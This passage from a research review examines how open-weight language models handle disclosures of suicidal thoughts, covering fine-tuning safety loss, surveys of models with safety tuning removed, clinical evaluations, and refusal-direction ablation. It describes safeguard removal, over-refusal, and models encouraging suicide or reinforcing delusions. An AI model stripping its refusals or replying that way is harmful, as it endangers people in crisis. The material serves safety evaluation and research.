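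The results for Qwen were less favourable. The Qwen group had not lost any safety on average, and the adapter raised its safety above the original assistant's level and recovered about 36 per cent of the overall gap. But the different ways of extracting the direction involved sharper trade-offs, with gains against misuse bringing larger increases in over-refusal or larger losses in general ability. An operator would have to test each patched model, particularly on disclosures, because a patch that worked on Llama might not suit Qwen. Han and Takahashi also do not claim that the adapter can withstand a deliberate attempt to defeat it by someone with access to the weights.

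Developers can also try to prevent the loss of safety during fine-tuning. Hsiung and colleagues added only a few safety examples to the fine-tuning data, but models still gave harmful answers 17 to 32 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Reddy and colleagues instead removed training examples that seemed likely to weaken safety. They compared the gradient of each example in the Tulu 3 dataset with the gradients of known unsafe answers, then deleted the 20 per cent of examples whose gradients were closest. Processing all 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

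Training on the filtered dataset made Qwen, Llama and OLMo models less vulnerable to an automated attack that searches for text to defeat a refusal. The attack's success rate fell by up to 22 per cent, and the models' general abilities mostly stayed the same or improved. This is experimental evidence that the removed examples contributed to the vulnerability. The filter also worked better than asking a language model to pick out unsafe examples.

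Many of those examples looked harmless, such as failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems and direct coding tasks. A search for dangerous words would not find them. The gradients did not always transfer well between models, though, so a filter built with one model may miss examples that affect another. Success against an automated attack is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary conversations. A developer of a support chatbot would still have to check that the deleted fifth did not include conversations about distress that the model needs to learn from.

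## Surveys of community fine-tunes and models with safety tuning removed

Community developers have published thousands of open-weight models with the safety tuning deliberately removed. They have also published thousands of ordinary fine-tunes, usually without mentioning safety. Three surveys count between about 8,600 and 12,200 models with weak or missing safeguards, but many of these are compressed copies of the same originals. In tests, such models comply with most harmful requests. The counts show how easy these models are to find but not how often they hurt anyone, because none of the surveys measures how the models reply to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts.

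### How models change hands

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models. People publish fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies there. A merge combines the weights of several models, usually without further training. A compressed copy stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 Hugging Face models between June 2020 and August 2025. Among the most popular models, which they labelled by hand, compressed models accounted for 12.2 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8 per cent in 2024. Models fine-tuned by training only a small part of the weights made up 8.8 per cent, and merges 1.3 per cent. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models received more than 22 per cent of downloads of recently created models.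 These figures include image, speech and other models, and text generators accounted for only about a fifth of downloads in 2025.

Most people choose compressed copies of models for practical reasons. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads about popular models on Hugging Face and found that users turned to compression because their hardware had limited memory. Users often complained about poor documentation, but only four threads dealt with bias or content moderation.

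After a model has been modified several times, its users may have no idea what safety tuning it had. Suppose a company releases an assistant that handles disclosures of self-harm well. One person fine-tunes it on fiction, another merges the result with two other models, and a third compresses the merged model to fit on a laptop. An app developer then gives it a new name, which is all that someone confiding in the app sees.

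*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) documents a role-play model that combined six others in three stages. Two of the six had weak or missing safeguards. The paper also describes an erotic role-play app with more than 14,000 active users that had renamed the open-weight models it ran on, which hid their origin.

Compression seems to have little effect on how often models answer harmful prompts. The compressed copies that Lin and colleagues tested answered 68.1 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for the models they came from. The effect of merging is harder to predict. One merge answered 58.2 per cent, while two models that went into it answered 85.5 and 47.3 per cent. A user would need to know every model that a merge descends from to make even a rough guess about its safety.

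### The 10a Labs survey

The most recent survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face with 43 terms that strongly suggest missing safeguards and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. They also checked everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 repositories, the pages that hold the files of a model or dataset. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the repositories and excluded 30.3 per cent as false matches.

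That left 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgement, so the survey gives no estimate of how many models GPT-5 mislabelled or missed.

Many people make these models, but a few accounts produce most of the compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original model, and 61 per cent of them had published only one. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies. The largest of the three produced 36 per cent and takes requests from the public. Another converts models of every kind, and only 6 per cent of its more than 26,000 models had their safety tuning removed, so an account that publishes a copy isn't necessarily interested in removing safeguards.

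Copying makes the models hard to withdraw. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, and these would remain available if Hugging Face deleted the originals. The second-largest distributor has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of its models are still circulating.

In late 2025 a developer released a tool that automates the removal of refusals, and production then sped up. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The tool accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, which suggests that other methods also became more common. About 41 per cent of the models in the survey have 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers.

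10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such a model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. Another 76 were for sexual role-play. The general chatbots are the most relevant to self-harm because their users can bring up any subject. About 110 applications mention the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to a bot without choosing or downloading a model.

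10a Labs classed 25 per cent of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud, or for content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75 per cent ambiguous and had no category for harmless ones. Lin and colleagues examined a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications and considered most of them benign and only 14 malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The shares classed as malicious differ partly because Lin and colleagues applied a more lenient standard.

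### Why the totals differ

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models on Hugging Face up to July 2025, of which 8,647 are compressed copies. Excluding the copies leaves 2,951, compared with the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found later.

The two surveys also count different things. Lin and colleagues include any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. Their list contains GPT-J and the original Mistral 7B, both base models, as well as the DPO-trained chat model Zephyr. They trained a classifier on 1,218 models with safeguards and 1,218 without, then used it to classify other models based on their descriptions, parent models and training datasets.

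*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports a third count of 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total may include role-play models that kept their safety tuning.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 | Up to September 2025 |
| Models counted | 12,182 | 11,598 | 8,608 |
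| Of which compressed copies | 8,164 | 8,647 | More than half use a file format designed for consumer hardware |
| What counts | Deliberate removal of safety behaviour | Lack of safeguards, including models that never had any | A match with the search terms |
| Who or what decided | GPT-5 | A classifier trained on labelled examples | Keyword filters |

The definition affects download figures even more. Lin and colleagues' average implies about 179 million downloads, more than a quarter of them from five base models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen assistant. The 179 million figure overstates the audience for models with safety tuning removed because it includes many downloads of ordinary base models.

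Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Sokhansanj notes that the same person may download a model again for each new computer or rented server, while an app can serve thousands of people from one download. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and still call the result a proxy.

All three surveys started from keyword searches, so they can miss models whose makers don't advertise that they removed the safety tuning. The searches are also unlikely to find fine-tunes that lost their safety tuning by accident, because the makers may not know it happened.

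### Do the labels match the behaviour?

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0 per cent of the prompts, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unmodified models. GPT-5 labelled the answers, and its labels almost always matched Sokhansanj's own on a sample of 300. The selection favoured large and recent models from each family, so the average may not hold for the thousands of small models that people run at home.

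Lin and colleagues tested 84 models their classifier had labelled as lacking safeguards and 22 it had labelled as having them. The first group answered 69.3 per cent of 55 harmful prompts, and the second answered 23.1 per cent. For prompts about physical harm, the closest category to self-harm, the rates were 67.6 and 22.1 per cent. Many models advertised as unrestricted therefore still refuse some requests.

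The researchers counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 refusal phrases, so nonsense would also count as compliant. They separately had language models score how harmful the answers were, which helps, but *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that automated safety judgements become unreliable when a fine-tuned model's answers are incoherent.

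### What ordinary fine-tuners disclose

Most people who fine-tune models aren't trying to remove safety tuning. In January 2026, before testing their method of patching models, Han and Takahashi surveyed fine-tuned models published on Hugging Face. They chose the four most frequently fine-tuned parent models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and found 2,688 models derived from them. They used a keyword filter to select the 1,298 whose model cards, the descriptions on their pages, mentioned fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to check what each card disclosed.

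Of those 1,298 cards, 1,067 described the task and 1,060 the training method, but only 362 named the dataset. Only 147 mentioned safety, or about 5 per cent of all the models found. Even that figure overstates the makers' attention to safety, because a card that announced the removal of refusals also counted. Among 3,353 models derived from the larger Llama 3.1 8B, 324 cards mentioned safety.

Han and Takahashi then hand-picked a few well-documented models that covered different tasks and methods. The table compares seven of them with the safety-tuned assistant from the same family. A negative number means the model did worse than the assistant, which in the last column means it over-refused more.

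| Family and training | What the card says about safety | Safety score, points | Harmless prompts accepted, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, conversation with a content-safety dataset | Describes safety measures | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama, refusals removed | Announces the removal | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama, code | Nothing | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama, step-by-step reasoning | Nothing | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, competitive programming | Nothing | −13.5 | −9.0 |
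| Qwen, harmful example answers | Nothing | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen, use of software tools | Mentions refusal penalties | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Safety fell far more in the Llama model trained on safety data than in the one whose maker had removed its refusals. Han and Takahashi conclude that safety notes on model cards are "a poor prior" for predicting behaviour. Knowing the parent model isn't enough either, since the Qwen fine-tunes ranged from 13.5 points less safe to 18.5 points safer. The safest of them also refused many more harmless prompts, which could leave someone who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts worse off.

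Individual rows call for some caution because every model was instructed to refuse unsafe requests politely, which may have hidden some of the damage. On a related set of answers, all three judges agreed only about 22 per cent of the time. Differences of 2 or 3 points could also be chance, since Fraser and colleagues saw larger gaps between copies of a model that differed only in random seed. The 13- to 18-point differences are harder to attribute to chance.

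### Role-play, companions and self-harm

Role-play is one of the main uses that makers advertise. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of their 11,598 models for words that indicated a purpose and found 3,446 offering sexual or other adult role-play. Some of the role-play was about self-harm. Another 237 models, about 2 per cent, were in a category that combined self-harm with mental health, which could include both supportive listeners and models that encourage self-harm. Each compressed copy of a model was counted separately.

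Evaluations of companion chatbots have mostly left out community fine-tunes and models with safety tuning removed. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, all directly from their developers, as companions to simulated users. In each conversation, a second model played a user with a particular background and tried to draw out one of 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including self-harm. The companion model saw only its character description and the conversation.

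Across all 13 categories, the average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8 per cent after one turn to 28.1 per cent after seven. The open-weight models differed widely, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro at 9.9 per cent after seven turns and Qwen3-32B at 57.9 per cent. Among the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 83.6 per cent did so only after the companion's first reply, so a single-prompt test would have missed most of the failures. Because the simulated users applied deliberate pressure, these rates don't describe ordinary conversations.

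Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, simulated vulnerable users of Replika, a commercial companion app. Replika frequently mirrored or normalised unsafe content, including self-harm. Because Replika is a finished product, its behaviour isn't evidence about the role-play models on Hugging Face. Liao and colleagues' method would work on those models too, and comparing each one with its parent model could show whether role-play training makes replies about self-harm worse.

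### Why people remove safety tuning

Makers give several reasons for removing safety tuning. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, the developer of the automated tool compares AI to a search engine and says criminal use follows from AI being a tool. He objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also argues that powerful people will have unrestricted models anyway, and that withholding such models from everyone else would entrench that power.

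Other reasons are more practical. The head of an AI security company told NPR that models without safeguards help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and another researcher said police might use them to simulate attacks. Lin and colleagues found 2,369 models advertised for adult storytelling and 390 for medical advice or anatomy. They explain that makers built models for medicine, coding and security partly because safety-tuned models often refuse questions in those fields.

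The complaint about over-refusal has some basis, since a safety-tuned model could easily turn away a novelist writing about a character's suicide or a nurse asking about overdoses. But removing all refusals also removes the ones that protect a person who asks for a method during a crisis. The surveys don't test whether removing refusals changes replies to people who only disclose distress.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, worries more about the encouragement models give than the information they provide. He told NPR that some of the altered models respond to violent plans with a "bubbly persona", and asked listeners to imagine the effect on someone with no other social connection. The same enthusiasm could be dangerous for a suicidal person. Hunter was describing responses he had seen and did not report any cases of harm, which would be hard to find because the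 conversations stay on private computers.

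## Evaluations of how open-weight models respond to self-harm

Several groups have tested how finished open-weight models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Most of the training experiments and surveys don't cover this. The models usually respond with sympathy and seldom give openly harmful answers. They do worse at naming the danger, encouraging the person to keep talking, and noticing risk behind a practical request. Results differ widely between open-weight models, but none of these evaluations can identify which training step is responsible.

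### Seven disclosures to OLMo 2

Judd and colleagues conducted the most detailed clinical evaluation of a single open-weight model. They recruited 43 US mental health workers, three of them trainees, to talk to OLMo-2-32b and rate its replies. Nearly nine in ten had treated a client with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the previous year.

The conversations followed a script based on seven risk factors from a large research review: a past stay in a psychiatric hospital, a past suicide attempt, past suicidal thoughts, past self-injury without suicidal intent, stressful life events, hopelessness and a diagnosis of depression. Clinicians wrote statements that each introduced one factor, and the researchers arranged them into five sequences, one per fictional client, with the factors in random order. Participants reworded each statement, sent it to the model and rated the reply before moving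 on to the next. In July 2025 they rated 829 replies, using the five codes from *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, by Santos, Shah and colleagues.

| What the reply contained | How often |
|---|---|
| Empathy or concern | Nearly always |
| General encouragement to seek help | Nearly always |
| A specific resource, such as a named helpline | 41% of replies |
| Explicit recognition of the risk, on the first turn | 85% for past self-injury, 27% for past suicidal thoughts |
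| An invitation to continue the discussion | 14% of replies |

The percentages for recognising risk are estimates from a statistical model, but the gap between them is too wide to be chance. Recognition also improved as the person disclosed more. The odds of recognising risk rose by about 62 per cent every two turns, so a probability of 27 per cent at the first turn would reach about 60 per cent by the seventh.

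When a person mentioned past suicidal thoughts, OLMo was less likely to name the risk than when the person expressed hopelessness, but the odds that it would give a specific resource were 27 times higher. A mention of suicide seems to have led OLMo to refer people to help more reliably than it led OLMo to acknowledge what they had said.

Invitations to keep talking became rarer as the conversation went on. For a person who mentions past self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from about 5 per cent on the first turn to 0.8 per cent on the seventh. The seventh-turn estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5 per cent), but the decline is statistically significant.

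Judd and colleagues interpret the decline as withdrawal from people who express suicide risk. However, every turn both lengthened the conversation and added a risk factor, so the design can't separate the two effects. A comparison with seven turns on an unrelated topic such as moving house would have shown whether OLMo invites less discussion in any long conversation. The cause may matter little to the person, who receives almost no encouragement to continue after disclosing seven reasons for concern.

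The study covers one language model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. The person who wrote each message was the only one who rated the reply to it. The statistical model accounts for some raters being stricter than others, but it can't show how much two clinicians would disagree about the same reply.

Clinicians have found problems in other models too. Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan (2024) tested ten off-the-shelf and four fine-tuned models on questions about conditions such as psychosis, depression and suicidal thoughts, and concluded that most could cause harm in an emergency. The five codes come from a study of six major models by Sentio, a therapist training programme. Sentio's summary of the study, *Original Research*, reports that none of the six met basic clinical safety standards. Many of those models have since been replaced, so these results are better evidence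 of a recurring problem than of how today's models perform.

### DeepSeek and Llama on the same messages

To show whether open-weight models have similar weaknesses, a study has to test more than one. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared two, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Llama 4 Scout, with three closed models. The 2,046 test messages came from 12 public datasets that include counselling transcripts, support forum posts and synthetic conversations. Each model answered every message three times, with no instructions or earlier conversation.

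OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" group. It then scored every answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by a team that included psychologists and people with experience of mental illness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 1.

| Model | Weights | All messages | Self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Closed | 0.26% | No more than 1.2% |
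| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Open | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Closed | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates of harmful answers are low partly because about 60 per cent of the messages did not indicate a crisis. For self-harm, Llama's rate was two and a half times DeepSeek's, but that category has only 139 messages. Each model answered every message three times, and about 20 of Llama's 417 answers were harmful, compared with about eight of DeepSeek's. A few difficult messages could therefore account for much of the gap.

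Open weights alone don't predict how a model will respond. The paper links Llama's results to its suggestion that safety is less centrally enforced in open models, but DeepSeek's weights are open too, and the model with by far the most harmful answers is closed. Open weights do allow others to change a model afterwards, but this test used Llama with its default settings, so it isn't evidence about community fine-tunes.

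The ranking also depends on whether it is based on harmful answers alone or on the average score. GPT-4o mini gave fewer harmful answers about self-harm than Llama but had a worse average score, at 3.74 compared with 4.10. It often apologised, said that it couldn't provide the help the person needed and recommended a professional. The judge typically gave such answers a 3.

DeepSeek scored well on both measures, but the researchers found its replies formal and emotionally muted, with long factual explanations. When Llama failed, it often opened with a brief warning and then gave detailed, dangerous information. The failures were more common when someone asked a factual-sounding question without giving a reason. All the models struggled with such questions, even though models could recognise many of them as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them.

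### Simulated people in crisis

A conversation can also become dangerous gradually, which tests that use single messages don't capture. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published an evaluation of 77 model variants from eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Language models simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and held more than 50,000 conversations with the models being tested. AI judges looked for 14 behaviours that the researchers had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

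The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped people connect with human support more often than older ones did. Models still differed widely in how they handled delusions and mania. The newest ones reinforced these in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These ranges pool open and closed models, so we can't tell from them whether open-weight models have improved as much as closed ones.

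Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. Recent models were still willing to help with fiction or role-play about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about their own death. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the evaluation, reports that most models were also too willing to help with farewell notes. Transluce more cautiously gives farewell notes as an example of the few remaining cases of models helping someone prepare for death. The evidence of a continuing problem is therefore stronger for creative writing than for farewell notes.

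Refusing all such requests would be over-refusal. A model could instead ask whether the story is about the user before continuing, though one question won't settle every case. Clinicians also know less about how half of the 14 behaviours, including help with such writing, affect people in crisis.

Axios reported that models increasingly mixed helpful and harmful content in the same reply. A model might urge the person to seek support but still write the requested material. Older models were more likely to give only the harmful content, so the mixed replies are an improvement, but adding a hotline doesn't make the rest of the reply safe.

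OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer chatbots with the same models offered to developers. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the consumer versions were not generally safer. If this also holds for open-weight models, a model downloaded and run without the company's other systems would lose the banners but keep much of what makes its replies good.

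Even a model that makes more referrals may not make enough. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on newer research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Similarly, OLMo's replies were almost always empathetic, but only 41 per cent included specific resources.

### Rare failures in open-weight models

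Harmful replies can be so rare that an ordinary test misses them. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), another Transluce project, searched for them in six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. One method gradually altered prompts to bring out a chosen behaviour, using access to the model's internals. Another generated and tested prompts in bulk. The resulting catalogue has more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and over 175,000 conversations.

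Some of the failures involve self-harm. When a user asked for a ritual to seal a friendship, Nemotron 3 Ultra gave one that involved serious injury. A seriously ill user described the cost of his care and asked how he could help his family. He hadn't mentioned suicide, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged him to end his life. In the same reply, the model then gave the 988 crisis line, urged him to talk to a professional and described feeling like a burden as a symptom of depression.

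Qwen's reply would earn credit for empathy, encouragement to seek help and a specific resource under the five codes that Judd and colleagues used. The codes record whether good elements are present, but none records encouragement of suicide, so an evaluation of disclosures needs a separate check for harm.

Automated searches can exploit scoring mistakes as well as weaknesses in the model. Chowdhury and colleagues' first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. Human reviewers then checked the examples the search had found, and the researchers revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the human labels.

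These examples show that the models can fail badly after a single, fairly ordinary message. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers searched for failures. When the researchers repeated the prompts, some behaviours appeared in 1 per cent of replies and others in almost all of them. Even when the rate for one prompt is high, a developer still doesn't know how many real users will write something similar.

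Older models have this problem too. An earlier Transluce study trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's careers page, *3b1b Talent*, the agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. The method estimates a lower bound on how strongly a model tends towards a behaviour, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is safe.

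### The claim that safety training is clinically harmful

Safety training may also make a model cautious in the wrong way. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, mainly in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail, and the therapist helps them stay with the distress instead of avoiding it. Breathing exercises or reassurance during the account can interrupt the treatment.

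The researchers gave four models 250 moments from a dataset of exposure therapy conversations. Another AI model had sorted these by urgency, from routine to "imminent risk". Three AI judges compared the models' replies with what a therapist following the treatment protocol would say. Qwen 3.5 122B and gpt-oss-20b are the open-weight models in the table. The first three columns of figures show average scores for therapeutic appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 1.

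| Model | Routine (12 scenes) | Near crisis (175 scenes) | Imminent risk (6 scenes) | Flags for misplaced crisis resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 139 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 50 |

All four models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress in routine scenes, and three did so at almost every level of urgency. The most common mistake was to interrupt the memory by directing the patient's attention back to the room. Gemini sometimes treated a remembered event as a present emergency and told the patient how to get to safety. The judges also flagged gpt-oss-20b for interruptions, and it gave 20 empty or nearly empty replies.

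Suhas BN and colleagues attribute the mistakes to RLHF safety training, but they infer this from the behaviour of finished models. They did not test any model before and after safety tuning, or compare RLHF with another method. The four models come from four developers and differ in size, data and training. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for gpt-oss, so "RLHF" is a poor description of its safety training.

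Differences between the models also complicate the explanation. Sonnet told patients "you are safe" in 34 per cent of its replies and gpt-oss-20b in only 1.6 per cent, yet Sonnet scored best for appropriateness and gpt-oss-20b worst. Sonnet almost never inserted crisis resources where they didn't belong, which the paper credits to better-calibrated training. If so, the problem is what safety training teaches a model to do in a particular setting, not safety training as such. The smaller models may also know less about exposure therapy.

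The sharp drop at imminent risk is based on only six scenes. The category is supposed to cover acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the paper's example is a patient remembering a hostage situation. The judges also disagreed about appropriateness (Fleiss' kappa = 0.272), with Claude Opus giving an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 giving 0.90. Their agreement about false reassurance was no better than chance.

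Better evidence comes from a second set of exercises, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a person learns to question distorted thoughts. The judges agreed much more closely on these (0.704). When the researchers made the thoughts more severe, one model's score for completing the exercise fell from 92 to 71 per cent, and the strongest model's score for avoiding safety interruptions fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Because each model is compared with itself, differences between developers can't explain these drops. The results support the claim that alarming content triggers the interruptions, but they don't show which training step taught the models to respond that way.

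Much of what the judges penalised would be reasonable outside therapy. Someone recounting an assault to a general-purpose chatbot has no therapist, no treatment plan and nobody to notice if the distress becomes overwhelming. The safest reply may be to bring their attention back to their surroundings and mention a crisis line. A developer can't train a model to respond well to both this person and a patient in supervised exposure therapy unless the model can tell their situations apart.

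Safety training can also improve when clinicians help design it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. That result concerns a closed model and OpenAI's own standards, and it doesn't cover exposure therapy, but it is evidence against the idea that more safety training must make replies clinically worse.

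A narrower version of the paper's claim holds up. A model that passes a general safety test may still be unsuitable as a therapist, because the replies such tests reward can disrupt a treatment. Anyone building a therapy product on an open-weight model would need to test it for the specific treatment it will deliver, with clinicians who practise that treatment.

### What clinicians, AI judges and simulated users can establish

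An evaluation can use simulated users to send messages to a model, and clinicians, AI judges or both to rate its replies.

| Evaluation | Source of the person's messages | Who rated the replies | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judd and colleagues | Clinicians following a script | The same clinicians | Seven turns |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez | Public datasets | GPT-4o mini | One message |
| Transluce | Models playing 157 users | AI judges | Many turns |
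| Chowdhury and colleagues | Automated search | Gemma 4 31B | One message |
| Suhas BN and colleagues | A therapy dataset | Three AI judges | One reply within a session |

Clinicians are best placed to judge whether a reply meets a professional standard, but they are expensive and don't always agree. When two experts scored the same replies for Arnaiz-Rodriguez, their scores were within one point of each other 95 per cent of the time, but one expert gave the higher score in 33 per cent of cases and the other in only 7 per cent. Deciding what kind of crisis a message indicated was harder. Four experts chose the same category about two-thirds of the time, and they often disagreed about whether an anxious message indicated a crisis at all.

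AI judges can rate tens of thousands of replies under the same instructions. GPT-4o mini gave almost identical scores when it rated an answer three times, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Its scores were within one point of the experts' 84 per cent of the time. A one-point error matters more for a count of harmful answers than for an average, because the count depends on whether an answer scores 1 or 2. The low rates for DeepSeek and Llama could therefore change noticeably if experts rated the same answers.

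The choice of judge matters too. Llama 4 Scout, which the researchers also considered as a judge, scored replies higher than the experts in 35 per cent of cases and lower in 7 per cent. A developer who used it to check their fine-tune would probably get inflated scores. AI judges can do much better on well-defined questions. Suhas BN and colleagues cite an earlier suicide-risk benchmark in which an AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians.

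Simulated users let researchers test dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to a harmful reply. The same simulated user can talk to every model, react to its replies and answer its questions. By contrast, the clinicians in Judd and colleagues' study had to move on to the next scripted disclosure even if OLMo's last reply included a good question.

The results depend on which users the researchers simulate. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a study that tested nine chatbots with 30 user profiles, in conversations of up to ten turns. Concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, so the average would change if the researchers included more of one group. Transluce used anonymised information about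 real conversations from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic, but it also designed many of them as difficult edge cases, so its rates don't estimate how often real users receive a bad reply.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most evaluations have focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. Its benchmark, made with more than 80 licensed experts, also covers everyday stress, relationships and supporting someone else. These conversations matter for self-harm because a person may talk about debt or a separation for some time before mentioning suicide, or may never mention it.

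None of these methods measures what happens to people after they read the reply. A rater can judge whether inviting the user to keep talking follows good clinical practice, but only research with real users could show whether it makes them more likely to seek help.

### Why a ranking does not identify the training method

The best results can't be credited to a particular training method, because the models differ in too many ways. *Between Help and Harm* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and Llama 4 Scout about 17 billion. DeepSeek's lower rate of harmful answers could come from its size, pretraining text, example answers, safety prompts or the judgements used to reward it. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its series, gave the fewest harmful answers.

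Reasoning settings can also affect the comparison. Arnaiz-Rodriguez tested DeepSeek with its visible reasoning switched off, so the result may not apply to its reasoning mode. In tests by Latif and colleagues, reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' rates of unsafe responses.

A model's ranking can change with the test. On OpenAI's harder self-harm test, gpt-oss-20b did better than GPT-4o with people who expressed an intention to harm themselves. On a test of exposure therapy, it came last of four models. OpenAI's graders checked whether replies were unsafe under its policies, while the judges in the therapy test compared replies with a treatment protocol. Neither result shows whether DPO, RLHF or RLAIF produces better replies to disclosures of self-harm.

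Even OLMo 2, whose training is fully documented, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning before clinicians evaluated it. It rarely invited users to continue the conversation, which could be due to any of these stages or to example conversations that mostly ended after one reply. Repeating the seven-turn script on the published checkpoints would show at which stage the invitations became rare. To test whether the training algorithm was responsible, researchers would have to train the same checkpoint on the same data with different algorithms, and have clinicians rate the replies without knowing which algorithm had produced them.

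## Experiments on refusal inside the model

With open weights, researchers can study what makes a model refuse, which its replies alone do not show. They read the model's internal activity as it processes a message, change that activity and check whether the reply changes. In many safety-tuned models, an internal signal is strong before a refusal and weak before an answer. The same signal contributes to refusals when people disclose suicidal thoughts. Suppressing it in two models nearly eliminated outright refusals, but a larger share of replies showed signs of risk. A response protocol written with clinicians reduced both outright refusals and signs of risk without changing the weights.

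### A dial for refusal

As a model reads a message, each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared these numbers for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one pattern, which they call a direction, that affected whether the model refused. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

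The evidence is causal because changing the signal changed the models' behaviour. Some of the 13 models learned safety through preference training and others through fine-tuning, so the signal isn't a by-product of one algorithm.

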